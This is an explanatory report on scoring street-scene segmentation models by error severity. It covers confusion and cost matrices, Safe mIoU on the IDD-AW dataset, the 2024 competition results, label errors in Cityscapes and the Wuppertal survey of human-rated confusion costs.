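# Severity-weighted evaluation of street-scene segmentation with human-assigned confusion costs

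## What does a street-scene segmentation model get scored on?

Semantic segmentation is the task of assigning one class from a fixed list to every pixel of an image. For an image taken from a car, the classes include road, sidewalk, person, car and traffic sign. The output is a label map, an image of the same size in which each pixel holds its assigned class. Researchers normally score a segmentation model by counting its right and wrong pixels, and every wrong pixel counts the same. In severity-weighted evaluation, people assign a cost to each kind of error, so that labelling a pedestrian as road counts more than labelling a car as a bus. Both kinds of score are calculated from the same table of pixel counts.

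### From pixels to labels

The model receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. For each pixel, it outputs one probability per class, and these add up to one. A pixel on the sleeve of a dark coat at dusk might get 0.55 for road, 0.40 for person and 0.05 for everything else. A label map holds only one class per pixel, usually the one with the highest probability. That rule labels this pixel road, and the label map omits the 40% chance of a person.

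*The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that when the model is unsure, the rule of choosing the most probable class leans towards classes that are common in the data, rather than less common ones such as people and traffic signs. Some other rules take costs into account.

A label map also does not separate individuals, so two people standing shoulder to shoulder form one patch of person pixels. In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) consider this a particular problem in traffic, where it often matters which person is about to step off the kerb.

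### Where the label map sits in a car

The driverless cars now carrying passengers rely on more than a camera's label map to steer. The best-documented case is the robotaxi company Waymo, whose *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a component that merges input over time from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. Its output includes objects and "semantics", information about what things are, which segmentation also supplies. The rest of the system uses this output to drive. *CaR1* (2025), a method for combining camera and radar data, starts from the observation that cameras are good for identifying things but unreliable for judging how far away they are. Waymo (2026) says that lidar and radar on its sixth-generation vehicles provide redundancy when something limits a camera's view. So if the camera model labels a pedestrian as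 road, the lidar may still detect a solid object in the way.

Research has moved in the same direction. Huang and colleagues cover newer tasks such as 3D object detection, which puts boxes around objects in space, and occupancy prediction, which labels small cubes of space instead of pixels. Some developers may be doing without a label map. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president, who has a rival product to sell, sees risks in competitors' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" AI systems. A system that goes straight from sensor data to driving need not produce a label map that outsiders could score.

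Pixel labelling is still used in practice. *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?* (2026), for example, used a ready-made segmentation model to label all of its driving images automatically. But a label map's score measures one component in isolation, and a claim about the car would need further evidence.

### Cityscapes

Most of the experiments on severity weighting use Cityscapes, a public dataset of street images. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*) collected the images by driving through 50 cities, mainly in Germany, from spring to autumn, and deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. Annotators outlined everything visible in 5,000 of the images by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Of these, 2,975 are for training models and 500 are for checking them during development. The organisers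 keep the labels of the remaining 1,525 private and use them to rank submissions.

The annotators used 30 classes, and the benchmark scores 19 of them:

- road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain and sky;
- person and rider;
- car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle.

The class definitions are more specific than their names. A person is anyone who would mainly use their legs to move, and a rider is anyone relying on a device, which includes wheelchairs and skateboards. Someone standing beside a bicycle with both legs on the same side of it is a person. The driver of a closed car is part of the car. Animals, luggage and buggies go into a leftover category called void. Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite*, the page that sets out the scoring rules, excludes void pixels from the score, so labeling a dog as road doesn't lower a model's score.

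The dataset's ground-truth labels are also not perfectly reliable. Cordts and colleagues found that two annotators who separately labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after excluding pixels that either annotator had marked void.

### Counting right and wrong pixels

Suppose a test image has 10,000 pixels that count, 9,000 of them road and 1,000 person, and a model produces the following result.

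| | True class: road | True class: person |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted road** | 8,900 | 200 |
| **Predicted person** | 100 | 800 |

This is a confusion matrix. A confusion is an error described by its predicted class and its true class. Each entry N(k, y) is the number of pixels of true class y that the model predicted as class k. Rows are predicted classes and columns are true classes, so correct pixels lie on the diagonal. Here N(road, person) = 200, which means the model labelled 200 person pixels as road. The opposite confusion, N(person, road), covers 100 road pixels that the model labelled as person.

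The standard scores come straight out of this table. For the class person:

- Precision is the share of pixels predicted as person that are right: 800 / (800 + 100) = 88.9%.
- Recall is the share of true person pixels that the model found: 800 / (800 + 200) = 80.0%.
- Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the correct pixels by all pixels that either are person or were predicted as person: 800 / (800 + 100 + 200) = 72.7%.

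A model can raise its recall for the person class by labeling everything as a person, or its precision by labeling almost nothing as a person. IoU falls in both cases, which is why it became the main measure. For road, the same calculation gives 8,900 / (8,900 + 200 + 100) = 96.7%. Mean IoU is the unweighted average over classes, here (72.7 + 96.7) / 2 = 84.7%. The real benchmark averages over 19 classes and sums each class's counts over the whole test set before dividing.

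Averaging over classes keeps road and buildings, which fill most of a street picture, from dominating the score as they do in the simpler share of correct pixels (97% in the example). Cordts and colleagues tried a predictor that outputs the same map for every image, giving each position the label most frequent there in the training data. Its IoU was 80.0% for road but zero for person, and its mean IoU was 10.1%.

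Scores have risen considerably since the 2016 paper, where the best mean IoU was 67.1%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 86.7% for a very large vision model trained mostly without labels, and 87.0% for a competitor. *Retrieve and Segment* (2026) still uses the 86.7% as its reference figure for fully trained systems. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, because developers can test on either the public validation images or the withheld ones. General-purpose AI is now good at basic segmentation too. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra segmented still images better than a specialist reference model, though the test was not specific to street scenes.

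### What the counts leave out

A busier image might have 8,000 pixels of road, 500 of person, 1,000 of car and 500 of bus. Suppose Model A labels 100 of the person pixels as road, while Model B labels 100 of the car pixels as bus. Neither model makes any other mistakes.

| | Model A (person labelled as road) | Model B (car labelled as bus) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pixels | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Road IoU | 98.8% | 100% |
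| Person IoU | 80.0% | 100% |
| Car IoU | 100% | 90.0% |
| Bus IoU | 100% | 83.3% |
| Mean IoU | 94.7% | 93.3% |

The two models label the same share of pixels correctly. Model A has a higher mean IoU, even though it missed a fifth of a pedestrian and model B only mistook one type of vehicle for another.

Each wrong pixel counts twice in mean IoU, once as a pixel missing from its true class and once as a surplus pixel in the predicted class. Its effect on the score depends on the sizes of those two classes. A hundred surplus pixels barely lower the IoU of a road class with 8,000 pixels, but they noticeably lower the IoU of a class with 500. Mean IoU therefore counts every wrong pixel as one error but weights it by class size, which is unrelated to who gets hurt.

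Size also matters within a class. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) shows one Cityscapes image in which a nearby car's side mirror takes up about 2,000 pixels, and another in which an entire distant car takes up about 1,000. A model that misses the distant car gets about half as many pixels wrong as one that misses only the mirror. The same goes for people, and a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance.

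To address this problem, Cityscapes has from the start included a second score, the instance-level IoU. It multiplies each pixel of an object by the average size of objects in that class divided by the size of that object. If the average car covers 10,000 pixels, each pixel of a 1,000-pixel car counts ten times, so the small car has the same total weight as a big one. False alarms keep their ordinary weight because a label map does not show which object a surplus pixel belongs to. When Cordts and colleagues shrank the correct labels by a factor of eight and enlarged them again, losing only fine detail, the ordinary IoU for person was still 88.9%, but the instance-level IoU was 78.4%.

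It is less clear how much this size bias matters for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks on 12 datasets and scored them both on pooled images and image by image, which reduces the advantage of large objects. The image-by-image scores were generally lower, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed. This suggests that the size bias mostly raises all the networks' scores together.

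Correcting for size doesn't account for the kind of mistake. The instance-level score counts a pixel of a missed person the same whether the model labeled it road or rider, even though the difference between a person and a rider may depend on which side of a bicycle someone's leg is on.

### A cost for each pair

The obvious repair is a second table. A cost matrix has the same layout as the confusion matrix, with predictions in the rows and truths in the columns, but its cells hold costs instead of counts. C(k, y) is the cost of predicting class k when the truth is y. The diagonal is zero, since a correct label costs nothing, and in the definition that Chan and colleagues use, every other cell is greater than zero. With invented numbers, the road and person part might look like this:

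| | True class: road | True class: person |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted road** | 0 | 50 |
| **Predicted person** | 1 | 0 |

The confusion matrix and the cost matrix have the same layout, so each count in the first has its cost at the same position in the second. The weighted score starts from these pairs of counts and costs.

The two off-diagonal cells involve the same two classes but differ by a factor of 50. The matrix doesn't have to be symmetric, and a symmetric one would be strange for street scenes. The car may brake unnecessarily if the model labels empty road as a person, but it may drive on and kill someone if the model labels a person as road. Chan and colleagues also compare an unjustified emergency stop with an overlooked pedestrian, and conclude that the stop should be penalized much less. It still needs some penalty, since the car behind may fail to stop in time. Other pairs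 are asymmetric too. Labelling sidewalk as road could send a car towards pedestrians, while labelling road as sidewalk might only leave it waiting.

IoU barely reflects this distinction. Swapping the two errors in the first example, so that the model misses 100 pixels of the person and wrongly labels 200 others as person, raises mean IoU only from 84.7% to 85.9%. Missed pixels lower the score slightly more than wrongly added ones because of how the fraction is computed, not because anyone chose to weight them more.

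Someone has to choose the values in a cost matrix. Nineteen classes make 361 cells, and excluding the diagonal leaves 342 separate costs to set. A symmetric matrix would need only half as many, but it would penalize predicting a pedestrian who isn't there as heavily as missing a real one.

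## How is severity put into the score?

To weight errors by severity, multiply each count in the confusion matrix by the cost at the same position in the cost matrix, add up the products and divide by the number of pixels. The result is the expected cost per pixel:

expected cost per pixel = (sum of C(k, y) × N(k, y) over all pairs) / (number of pixels)

Lower scores are better, and a perfect label map scores zero. "Expected" means that the cost is averaged over all pixels in the test images.

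### An example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose the test images contain 8,000 road pixels and 1,000 person pixels. Model A labels 90 of the person pixels as road. Model B labels 100 of the road pixels as person. Neither makes any other mistake.

For example, labelling a person as road has a cost of 10^4.74 (about 55,000), while labelling road as a person has a cost of 10^3.72 (about 5,200). Both values come from the Wuppertal survey, which asked the public online in 2019 and 2020 how serious various confusions would be.

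| | Model A (person labelled as road) | Model B (road labelled as person) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pixels | 90 | 100 |
| Road IoU | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Person IoU | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| Mean IoU | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Total cost | 4.95 million | 0.52 million |
| Expected cost per pixel | 550 | 58 |

Model A's mean IoU is about a tenth of a percentage point higher than Model B's, but its errors have more than nine times the total cost. The survey's exact values hardly matter here, because Model B has the lower total cost whenever a missed person pixel costs more than 1.11 times as much as a false one (100 divided by 90), and few people would choose a lower ratio. The exact values can matter much more with 19 classes and errors spread over many class pairs.

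If every confusion costs 1, the expected cost per pixel is the share of wrong pixels, 1.0% for A and 1.1% for B. So the ordinary share of correct pixels implies a cost matrix in which all mistakes are equally bad. In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) make the same point about the rule of choosing the most probable class. This rule minimises cost for someone who considers all confusions equally serious, an attitude they call "robotistic".

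*AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026), a study of segmentation for inspecting drainage pipes, uses an IoU in which important classes count for more. Weighting classes this way would take 19 numbers instead of the cost matrix's 342, but it wouldn't help here because Model A has the higher IoU for both road and person. It wins under any class weights, even if person gets all the weight. A missed person pixel and a false person pixel both lower the person IoU, and a weight on that class can't change the penalty for one without changing it for the other.

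Weighting errors by severity takes little extra computation because the confusion matrix already exists, but unweighted scores remain common. *Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation* (2026), for example, builds a single confusion matrix over all pixels and computes only mean IoU and mean F1 (another balance of precision and recall) from it. Anyone who keeps such a matrix can calculate an expected cost later without running the model again.

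They should check the matrix's orientation, though, because that study puts the true class in the rows, where this report puts predictions. Multiplying such a matrix by a cost matrix with predictions in the rows would assign every missed person the cost of a false alarm. In the example, it would give A a cost of 52 and B a cost of 611.

### What to divide by

Instead of dividing the total cost by all pixels, one can average the cost within each true class and then across classes, or divide the total by the number of wrong pixels only. The difference shows in a third model, C, which makes all 90 of A's mistakes and also labels 900 road pixels as person.

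| Divide the cost by | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 550 | 58 | 1,074 |
| Pixels of each true class, then average over classes | 2,473 | 33 | 2,768 |
| Wrong pixels only | 54,954 | 5,248 | 9,767 |

Dividing by all pixels makes the score depend on how much easy scenery the test images contain. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled sky pixels would halve A's cost to 275 without any change to the model. Costs can still be compared between models tested on the same images, because the denominator is the same, but not across datasets.

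Dividing by class removes that problem, but the costs no longer mean what the people who supplied them intended. In the example there are eight times as many road pixels as person pixels, so each person pixel now counts eight times as much as a road pixel. Even if all confusions cost 1, model B comes out ahead, with 0.6% against 4.5%. Perhaps the extra weight is welcome, since pedestrians are rarer than road and more vulnerable. But in the survey's figures a missed person pixel is about 10 times as bad as a false one, and after dividing by class it counts as 84 times as bad. That ratio would change again in a street with more pedestrians.

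Dividing by the number of wrong pixels gives the average severity of a mistake, regardless of how many there are. Model C makes all of A's errors plus 900 more, yet its score is less than a fifth of A's. A developer could therefore improve this score by adding minor mistakes. The score is useful for describing a model's errors when reported with their count, but it would be a bad way to choose a model.

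### The unit is arbitrary, the ratios are not

A cost of 550 per pixel is in arbitrary units. Multiplying the whole cost matrix by ten multiplies every model's cost by ten and leaves their ranking unchanged. Chan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for decisions: multiplying all costs by the same factor never changes which class has the lowest expected cost.

Dividing by the largest cost in the matrix gives a more readable score, 0.0100 for model A and 0.0011 for model B. On this scale, B's 100 false person pixels are as bad as about 10 missed person pixels. Another option is to compare each model with one that ignores the image. Labelling every pixel as person would give an average cost of about 4,665 per pixel, and labelling every pixel as road about 6,106. Model A's cost is 12% of the lower figure, and model B's is 1%.

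Researchers outside segmentation have used a similar device. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) defines a "cost detection rate" as one minus the ratio of the cost of missed failures to the cost of all failures. The unit of cost cancels out. The formula leaves out false alarms, so a predictor that always predicts failure gets a perfect score. The study also reports a cost-weighted F1 score, which includes false alarms.

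Unlike a change of unit, a change in the ratios between costs can alter how models rank, even when all confusions stay in the same order of severity. If someone entered the exponents, 4.74 and 3.72, instead of the powers of ten, model A's cost would be only 15% higher than model B's, instead of nine times as high. Adding a constant to every cost would also shrink the ratios.

### One large entry can decide everything

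Model C makes 990 mistakes. The 90 missed person pixels are 9% of these mistakes but account for 51% of the cost. With an invented cost of 100 for labelling a car as a bus, one missed person pixel would outweigh more than 500 car pixels labelled as bus.

Severity weighting is partly meant to let the worst mistakes dominate the score. If missing a pedestrian is far worse than any other mistake, missed pedestrians should dominate. But the score then depends on few pixels, which come from even fewer people. A model can win or lose because of one pedestrian behind a parked van, and a different set of test images might contain no such pedestrian. A single total also doesn't show which kind of mistake produced it. Publishing the class pairs that contribute most to each total would show whether two models differ on many kinds of confusion or only one.

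Mushrooms provide a good example of a benchmark with one very large entry. FungiCLEF is an annual competition in identifying species of fungi, mostly from photographs. Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024), in *FungiTastic*, a related dataset built on two decades of Danish fungus records, set out the cost that they defined for the competition:

- 100 for taking a poisonous species for an edible one;
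- 1 for taking an edible species for a poisonous one;
- 0 if the true and predicted species are both edible or both poisonous.

The score is the sum of these costs divided by the number of samples, which is the same calculation as the expected cost per pixel but applied to mushrooms. The dataset's main training set has 2,829 species, so a full cost matrix would have about eight million cells. Sorting the species into two groups leaves only two nonzero costs. Confusions within a group cost zero, so a classifier can mistake every edible species for another edible species and still get a perfect score.

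The cost of 100 can also make a useless classifier score better than an accurate one. Take 1,000 mushrooms, of which 200 are poisonous. A classifier that gets 990 right but labels 10 poisonous ones as edible has an average cost of 1.0, while one that calls everything poisonous has an average cost of 0.8. The score therefore has to be reported alongside an ordinary measure of accuracy. The problem doesn't arise in the street example, because the ratio between the two costs is only about 10 and most of the pixels are road. Labelling everything as person there gives an average cost more than eight times that of model A.

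### Safe mIoU

Filling in hundreds of costs is laborious, and people can dispute each one. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues avoid this in *IDD-AW* (2024) by deriving severity from a label tree, which sorts the classes into groups and subgroups. IDD-AW is their dataset of 5,000 street images from India, taken in rain, fog, low light and snow. Its tree has four levels, with seven broad groups at the top, such as living things and vehicles, and 30 classes at the bottom. Their score, Safe mIoU, is mean IoU minus a penalty that grows with the distance in the tree between the true and predicted classes.

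The tree distance d(c, s) is half the number of steps on the shortest path between classes c and s. Truck and bus have the same parent, so the path goes one step up and one step down, and the distance is 1. Sidewalk and motorcycle belong to different broad groups, and the path between them has six steps, so the distance is 3.

The developer also chooses a set of important classes. By default, this set includes everything except the sky and far objects. A narrower set includes only traffic participants, meaning living things and vehicles.

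For an important class c, the safe IoU is then

safe IoU(c) = IoU(c) − sum over all other classes s of (d(c, s) / n) × N(s, c) / U(c)

Here N(s, c) is the confusion matrix entry for predicted class s and true class c, U(c) is the denominator of the ordinary IoU for class c, and n is the number of levels in the tree. For an unimportant class, the sum includes only important classes s. An error therefore goes unpenalized only if its true and predicted classes are both unimportant. Safe mIoU is the average over all classes and equals mean IoU when no classes are important.

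Shaik and colleagues put the possible range at −1 to 1. A class reaches −1 if the model labels all its pixels as a class at the greatest distance, provided that this distance equals n. Their numbers are hard to reconcile. They describe a tree with four levels and give 3 as the distance for their example of a severe error, but they also report a score of −99% for bicycles in snow, which is possible only if the greatest distance is practically equal to n. Either some classes are four apart, or the calculation used three levels.

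The paper is also inconsistent about the distance between person and rider, giving it as 1 in the text but 2 in the caption of its diagram. *Supplementary Material for IDD-AW* (2024) settles the matter in favour of 2, because the two classes share only the broad group of living things and have different parents below it. Using 2 instead of 1 doubles the penalty for confusing them. *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (Shaik, Nagar and colleagues, 2024) repeats both values.

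### What the tree distance measures

Safe mIoU also reverses the ranking of models A and B, as the survey's costs did, if we assume the maximum penalty (d/n = 1) because person and road are in different broad groups. Model A's safe IoU for person is 91.0% − 9.0% = 82.0%, and its Safe mIoU is 90.4%. Model B loses 100/8,000, or 1.25 percentage points, on road, and its Safe mIoU is 94.2%.

Safe mIoU penalizes missing a person more than imagining one because it divides the penalty by the size of the true class, and the person class is small. The tree distance is the same in both directions. If the sizes were swapped, so that a dense crowd covered 8,000 pixels and the road 1,000, a model that labels 100 person pixels as road would score 94.2%, higher than the 90.4% for a model that labels 90 road pixels as person. Safe mIoU tends to penalize missed people more, as it should, only because street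 datasets usually have far more road than people.

The tree also groups classes by what they are, which is only loosely related to what happens if a self-driving car confuses them. Labelling a pedestrian as a car or as road gets the same maximum distance, because person is in a different broad group from both. But a self-driving car should stop for another car and not for road, a difference that a cost matrix could express and the tree cannot.

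The method needs no survey, and anyone can reproduce it. Unlike mean IoU, it also distinguishes a truck labelled as a bus from a truck labelled as road. But choosing a tree still means choosing how heavily to penalise each confusion. Whoever drew the tree was thinking about how to organise labels, yet moving a class to another branch would change every model's safety score.

### Does the drop from mean IoU show anything?

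Shaik and colleagues tested a network called InternImage, in a larger and a smaller version. All figures are percentages.

| | Mean IoU | Safe mIoU, traffic participants only | Safe mIoU, default classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger version, all conditions | 64 | 60 | 51 |
| Larger version, snow | 53 | 43 | 28 |
| Smaller version, all conditions | 63.4 | 57.6 | 47.3 |
| Smaller version, snow | 49.2 | 38.5 | 23.3 |

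For some classes the gap was much wider. The larger version's IoU fell from 48 to 16 for sidewalk and from 5 to −22 for bicycle, but only from 85 to 81 for car. In snow, the score for curb fell from 23 to −46.

Shaik and colleagues see these gaps as evidence of dangerous errors missed by mean IoU, but the gaps alone can't support that, because the penalty is never negative and Safe mIoU can therefore never exceed mean IoU. Even a model whose only mistake was labeling a few trucks as buses would show a drop. Enlarging the set of important classes can only lower the score further, which is why the right-hand column has the lowest figures.

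Across all conditions, the larger version falls 36 points short of a perfect mean IoU, and the penalty subtracts another 13, or 0.36 points for each point already lost. In snow, it falls 47 points short and the penalty subtracts another 25, or 0.53 for each point lost. More errors alone therefore don't explain the larger penalty in snow. Either the errors there confuse classes that are farther apart in the tree, or a larger share of the lost IoU comes from missed pixels, which the penalty applies to directly.

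A new score is useful if it changes which model someone would pick. Here the choice stays the same, since the larger version of InternImage beats the smaller one on both measures, although its lead grows from about one point in mean IoU to about four in Safe mIoU. The two measures do rank individual images differently. In the *Supplementary Material for IDD-AW*, the model has a higher mean IoU on the rain example than on the low-light one (39.0 against 36.2), but a much lower Safe mIoU (8.2 against 26.4). In the rain example, it confused cars, bikes and riders with classes from other broad groups. Someone looking for the worst failures in a test set would find this example much sooner with Safe mIoU.

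For a comparison between models there is the 2024 competition, in which teams tried to get the highest Safe mIoU on IDD-AW. Thirty-four teams registered and eight made a final submission. Shaik, Nagar and colleagues list six entries and two baselines, here in order of mean IoU:

| Entry | Mean IoU | Safe mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| SixthSenseSegmentation | 68.54 | 63.52 |
| KweenCoders | 68.32 | 64.73 |
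| SemSeggers | 67.58 | 62.15 |
| Baseline with infrared images | 67.30 | 62.26 |
| Anidh & Krushna | 66.49 | 61.85 |
| Sanket | 64.82 | 60.22 |
| Baseline without infrared images | 64.70 | 60.56 |
| xmba15 | 32.18 | 17.91 |

KweenCoders won the $1,000 first prize, which SixthSenseSegmentation would have won on mean IoU. Shaik, Nagar and colleagues conclude that a higher mean IoU doesn't guarantee the safest model. That is true, but the eight entries in the table form 28 pairs, and the two scores rank only three of those pairs differently. In all three, the entries are less than 0.3 points apart on mean IoU, a difference that could easily come from chance in training.

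It is also unclear why KweenCoders did better. The team trained with two standard loss functions that don't include the tree distance, and it added near-infrared images that the runner-up didn't use.

The competition's published scores are also inconsistent. Shaik, Nagar and colleagues give a second column for traffic participants only, and its values are lower than the main column's. By the formula they should be higher, because fewer important classes mean fewer penalties. The column headings are probably swapped, since the values for the baseline without infrared images, 60.56 and 51.32, match the IDD-AW paper's 60 and 51 in reverse order. Ranking by either column instead of mean IoU reverses the order of the top two teams. IIIT Hyderabad, the organising institute, lists only five entries on the competition's website, and their order is the same by mean IoU and Safe mIoU. The entry with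 a mean IoU of 68.54 has a Safe mIoU of 54.54 on the website, which matches neither column.

On this evidence, Safe mIoU can separate models with nearly equal scores and help identify bad images, but it rarely changes the ranking when one model is clearly ahead. This may be partly because its penalties span a narrow range. The largest distance in Shaik and colleagues' examples is three times the smallest, whereas the survey's costs differ by a factor of ten even within a single pair of classes, depending on which is mistaken for the other.

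### Errors in the labels

Every score in this section treats the labels as correct. When an annotator makes a mistake and the model doesn't, the confusion matrix counts an error by the model, and the score then weights that error by its entry in the cost matrix.

Suppose a model labels all 9,000 pixels of the example correctly, but an annotator has marked 9 road pixels as person, perhaps by drawing an outline slightly too wide. The model then appears to have missed 9 person pixels. Its mean IoU is still 99.5%, but its expected cost per pixel is 55, nearly as much as model B's for 100 real mistakes. Only 0.1% of the labels need to be wrong for this to happen, and Cityscapes annotators disagreed on 2% to 4%.

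If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian and labels those pixels as road, a model that finds the pedestrian scores worse than one that doesn't, because every pixel it correctly labels as pedestrian counts as a false alarm, while the other model's miss isn't penalized. Annotators are most likely to make this mistake with small or half-hidden people, who are also difficult for models to detect.

Two re-checks of Cityscapes indicate how common such errors are. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the labels by deleting objects, changing their classes and adding objects that weren't there. They trained a network to find these errors, then ran it on the original labels. They reviewed its suggestions and those of an older method by hand, and confirmed 459 real errors in the 500 validation images. They stress that these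 are only some of the errors.

Their results also show how often a model is penalized for an annotator's mistake. Of 8,756 segments where a reference model's prediction failed to match the labels, 294 (about 3%) coincided with a known label error. The true share may well be higher, because the list of errors is incomplete. This is a minor problem when all errors have equal costs, but with a cost matrix the effect depends on which cells these segments fall into. A few person-sized segments in a high-cost cell could outweigh all the rest.

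Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators recheck Cityscapes and draw boxes around objects missing from the original labels. They found 5,249 missing boxes, equal to 8.4% of the original number, but only 85 objects with the wrong class. Experts then inspected all 500 validation images and estimated that the original annotations had missed 11.1% of the visible objects, and the new ones 3.8%. These figures are about boxes, so they don't translate directly into wrong pixels. If the original annotators treated two people in a crowd as one, a box is missing even though every pixel may be correctly labeled as person.

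They describe the ranking of object detectors as largely stable between the old and new labels, which seems fair across their four datasets. On Cityscapes, however, the detector that ranked first of six with the original labels came third with the corrected ones, and the fourth moved up to second. The top four were within about four points of each other with both sets of labels, so modest corrections were enough to reorder them, even without severity weights.

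The problem is easier to fix because the cost is concentrated in a few cells. Instead of re-checking every pixel of a test set, reviewers can start with the segments that contribute most to a model's total, such as those labeled as a person where the model predicts road, and check whether a person is really there.

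## How have people been asked to assign the costs?

The quickest way to fill in a cost matrix is for researchers to pick the numbers themselves. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) used plus signs: four for a pedestrian taken for background, three for a vehicle taken for background, two for a pedestrian taken for a vehicle, and one for every other confusion. These rank the confusions but don't show how much worse one is than another. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives every confusion in two sets of traffic signs a severity of 0, 1 or 2. Mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign gets a 0 because it is unlikely to endanger anyone.

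In 2019, Chan and colleagues wrote two opposing cost matrices for street scenes. The "altruistic" matrix assigns a cost of 1,000 to mistaking a person for road and 10 to mistaking a building for road. The "egoistic" matrix swaps these costs, since hitting a building is worse for the passengers than hitting a person. They called both matrices ad hoc, mentioned polling as another option, and then held a poll.

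### The Wuppertal survey

Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people answered 5,045 questions in an online survey run largely from the University of Wuppertal. Each question showed a street image from Cityscapes with one object highlighted. Participants judged how serious it would be if the car's software mistook the object for something else.

Nobody would sit through 342 class pairs, so Chan and colleagues merged the classes into six groups:

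- drivable: road;
- nondrivable: sidewalk and terrain;
- static: building, wall, fence, pole and vegetation;
- info: traffic lights and traffic signs;
- human: person and rider;
- dynamic: car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle.

The six groups leave out the sky because overlooking it doesn't cause dangerous situations. Six groups need only 30 costs, but nobody rated confusions within a group, such as mistaking a bicycle for a truck.

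Five sliders appeared below the image, one for each group the software might wrongly choose. Each slider had seven positions, the powers of ten from 1 to 1,000,000. A setting of 100 meant that the mistake was a hundred times as serious as confusing a car with a bus. The positions also had verbal labels, including "marginal" for 1, "nearly harmless" for 10, "fairly harmless" for 100 and "fatal" for 1,000,000. The average participant answered about ten questions and so set nearly 50 sliders.

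The survey randomly assigned each participant to imagine being either a passenger in the self-driving car or someone outside it, and participants kept that role throughout. Those in the passenger role gave 2,744 of the answers, and those in the outsider role gave 2,301.

### What the participants answered

The table gives the average costs as exponents of ten, first for passengers and then for outsiders. An entry of 4.74 means a cost of 10^4.74, so that mistake counts as about 55,000 times as serious as confusing a car with a bus.

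| Predicted group | True: drivable | True: nondrivable | True: static | True: info | True: human | True: dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drivable** | 0 cost | 4.12 / 4.42 | 3.97 / 4.36 | 3.75 / 4.00 | 4.74 / 5.51 | 3.97 / 4.71 |
| **Nondrivable** | 3.90 / 3.71 | 0 cost | 2.70 / 2.72 | 3.18 / 3.06 | 3.42 / 3.99 | 3.30 / 3.40 |
| **Static** | 3.34 / 3.70 | 2.50 / 2.13 | 0 cost | 2.70 / 2.41 | 3.51 / 3.56 | 3.07 / 3.46 |
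| **Info** | 2.96 / 2.97 | 2.96 / 2.46 | 2.76 / 2.79 | 0 cost | 3.51 / 3.70 | 3.13 / 3.08 |
| **Human** | 3.72 / 4.03 | 3.00 / 3.04 | 3.05 / 3.16 | 3.41 / 3.40 | 0 cost | 3.18 / 3.50 |
| **Dynamic** | 3.41 / 3.77 | 3.17 / 2.84 | 3.05 / 3.14 | 3.41 / 3.34 | 3.18 / 3.14 | 0 cost |

Both groups rated mistaking a human for drivable ground as the most serious confusion. They also rated the other confusions in the top row as serious, since in each case the software labels something else as free road. Both groups rated mistaking sidewalk or terrain for a static object as the mildest confusion in the table, but outsiders still considered it 135 times as serious as confusing a car with a bus.

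Survey respondents who imagined themselves as passengers in the car rated overlooking a person about six times as costly as overlooking a static object, and the outsiders rated it 14 times as costly. The passengers were therefore not egoistic in the sense of the 2019 matrix, which makes overlooking a building 100 times as costly as overlooking a person.

Chan and colleagues also split the same answers by gender, with 2,444 from women and 2,523 from men.

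| | Passengers | Outsiders | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human taken for drivable ground | 10^4.74 | 10^5.51 | 10^5.65 | 10^4.60 |
| Drivable ground taken for human | 10^3.72 | 10^4.03 | 10^4.14 | 10^3.73 |
| Ratio of the two | 10 | 30 | 32 | 7 |

In any cost matrix, only the ratios between costs matter. Outsiders gave a missed human six times the cost that passengers did, but they also gave a false alarm a higher cost, so their ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost is only about three times as high.

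The five sliders on a screen all concerned the same highlighted object, so participants could directly compare taking a human for road with taking a human for a traffic sign. They never saw taking a human for road side by side with taking road for a human, whose cost came from a different question and often from a different person. Only the car-bus confusion connects these two costs, and the connection is weak if people disagreed about how serious that confusion is.

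### What an average means on this scale

Suppose one person sets a slider to 1 and another sets it to 1,000,000. The ordinary average is about 500,000. Averaging the exponents, 0 and 6, gives 3, or a cost of 1,000, which is smaller by a factor of about 500.

Chan and colleagues averaged the exponents of the answers, which their appendix codes as whole numbers from 0 to 6. The published figures fit this. If the outsiders' answers were spread evenly over the six groups, about 380 of them concerned nondrivable ground. If Chan and colleagues had averaged the costs themselves, a single answer of 1,000,000 among those 380 would have pushed the average above 2,600, but the lowest cost in the column for nondrivable ground is 135.

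There is a good argument for averaging the exponents rather than the costs themselves. Someone who sets every slider one position higher than everyone else multiplies all their costs by ten, but the ratios between those costs stay the same. Averaging exponents keeps this difference from affecting the ratios in the average matrix, as long as everyone rates the same confusions. Averaging the costs would give that person ten times as much influence as the others.

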